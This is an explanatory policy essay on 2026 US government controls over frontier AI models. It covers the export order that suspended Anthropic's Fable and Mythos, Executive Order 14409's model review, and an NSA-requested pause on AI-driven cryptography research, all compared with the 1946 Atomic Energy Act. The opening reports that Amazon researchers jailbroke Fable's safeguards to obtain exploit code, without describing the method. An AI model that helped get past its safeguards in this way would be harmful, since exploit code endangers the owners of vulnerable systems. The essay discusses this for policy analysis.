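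Amazon researchers soon found a "jailbreak," a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted within about a day. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

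The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

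Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was reasonable given what Anthropic had said about Mythos. Fable ran on the same model as Mythos, so a good enough jailbreak might have given anyone Mythos's abilities.

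The jailbreak that prompted the order seems to have been much less serious. Amazon's researchers had used it to find several software flaws and to get code that exploited one of them. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the same code, including some of its own weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, barring foreigners from Fable did little to keep that ability from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts its report.

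The government relaxed the order in two steps. In a second letter on 26 June, it allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the June controls as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime." On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became available again on 1 July.

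By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised government testers earlier access to some new models and a share of its computing power for research. Some of these commitments continued earlier work, but others were new, and no law required them.

### Whether using a model is an export

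Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, can use to tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence. The letter cited as its authority the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the bureau require licences for items that foreign military intelligence might use.

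Lawyers questioned whether either authority covered what Anthropic was doing. Fable's users receive answers to their questions, but never the model's parameters or code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export controls. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation also applies only to particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country.

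The government's best answer relies on distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a foreign company can copy a model's abilities this way, giving that company access transfers some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. The rules do not count it as an export when a company gives a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

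The same essay discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. Zhang and Henderson similarly argue that an answer could be Restricted Data. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous answers.

No court decided whether the department had exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it had. The company dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. As in the *Progressive* case, the government's legal theory survived because the dispute ended before a higher court could rule on it.

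The order also had few checks inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Some people suspected that the June order was retaliation. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor in the order, but his argument does not depend on it. The Amazon report provides another explanation for the order.

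In late August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's label on Anthropic was unlawful and had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She was willing to question the government's claim of national security. But her ruling came about five months after the Pentagon acted, and a ruling that slow would have come too late to affect the June order, which lasted only 18 days.

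### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an order that explicitly avoided licensing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models."

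A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," which the government helps to choose. The order says this section does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority.

The agencies reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner, a vice president at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw in June what the government could do to Anthropic.

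His best evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked for this limit. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said he was working with the government towards a general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved one.

Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His main worry is secrecy. In theory, he writes, the administration could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

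People who usually oppose regulation have made similar criticisms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system involuntary preapproval. Kristian Stout, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), supported the executive order but warned that classified tests could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies.

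"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on developers, though GPT-5.6 is only one case and OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step. But AI developers have less legal protection than reactor companies had under nuclear licensing. The 1954 Act set out what reactor companies had to show to get a construction permit, and from 1957 they also got a public hearing. AI developers have no published standard to meet, and the executive order creates no rights they could enforce in court.

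Critics have proposed several remedies. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She wants independent research centres to assess the tests, and she wants the criteria for trusted partners to be published. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. Conner wants any restriction to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. He noted in *The Many Open Questions* (13 October 2026) that the framework was still secret.

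Earlier that month Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), it includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump said the force would consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others.

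In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December), VandeHei (2026) thinks that Clayton's oversight of the NSA almost certainly helped him get the job. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." He names neither the models nor his sources. Some of these may be Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, or they may all be models that the public has never heard of.

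### The pause in code-breaking research

In July AI companies could still publish new attacks on encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two that its researchers had found with an AI model, neither of which affected systems in use. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had since found problems with some encryption in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat," but the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to newer methods (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

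Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newest standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the government promptly and were keeping their methods secret. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

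The joint statement did not mention any request to stop research, and that claim comes from unnamed sources. A Reuters story of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of the two sources said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but he is not sure that every company agreed.

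Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering three further rules:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

The NSA had shown the companies its proposals, but Reuters could not establish whether these would be legally binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such work and "who sees what when." His remark supports the reports of government involvement but does not confirm the details.

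The security case for a pause is strong in the short term. If a hostile government learned how to exploit these weaknesses before banks and armies replaced their encryption, it might be able to read their messages. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work. A method for breaking codes does more harm if it gets out early, unlike the codes that academics wanted to publish in the 1970s.

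But defenders also need this research to learn which systems to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic argued that people trust encryption because it has survived repeated attempts to break it. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work themselves and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He also distrusts the NSA because it both breaks codes and protects them. He said outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

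The main weakness of a long pause at three American companies is that it may delay defenders' research more than it delays an attacker. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern AI in general, so China could be further behind in code-breaking, or closer. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, do not expect to finish replacing their own encryption until the first half of 2027, though their critical systems will be ready sooner. Other organisations will probably need longer.

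Clearances would create another problem, because American AI companies employ experts from all over the world. According to one of Reuters' sources, the government could classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and then forbid them to read it. The same could have happened to a scientist without a clearance under the 1946 Act.

### Law, secrecy and appeal compared with 1946

| Control | Legal authority | Who can see it | Who can appeal |
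|---|---|---|---|
| The 1946 Act | A statute | The law was public, but the data it covered was secret | Courts heard prosecutions, and the AEC set up hearings for people at risk of losing a clearance |
| Order of 12 June 2026 | A 2018 statute and export regulations, though lawyers dispute that they apply | A confidential letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published | One customer sued but dropped the case |
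| Executive Order 14409 | The president's general authority, with no specific statute named | The order is public, the test is classified and the framework is unpublished | No published procedure, and the order creates no right to sue |
| Reported requests to pause research | None made public | The companies, and the public through unnamed sources | No known procedure |
| Proposed clearances and first look | Not known | The companies have seen the proposals | Not known |

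The 1946 system was much harsher, with government ownership and the death penalty. But Congress had debated it for most of a year, and anyone could read the rules. In 2026 much of the control rests on documents the public cannot read, so a developer's competitors and customers can't easily tell whether officials are treating everyone alike.

Congress also has a smaller role than it did then. Members lack the Joint Committee's right to information, so they had to write to Lutnick to ask about his order, as in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Several senators sent a similar letter about the unpublished framework. The ATOMIC Act would require reports to Congress, but only on nuclear risks, and it has not passed.

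Soghoian described the NSA's plan as "nationalising" research on encryption. Under the proposals Reuters describes, the government could decide who does the research and see the results first, though it would not own the research. These powers would bring back part of the 1946 Act's control of information, but not its control of materials.
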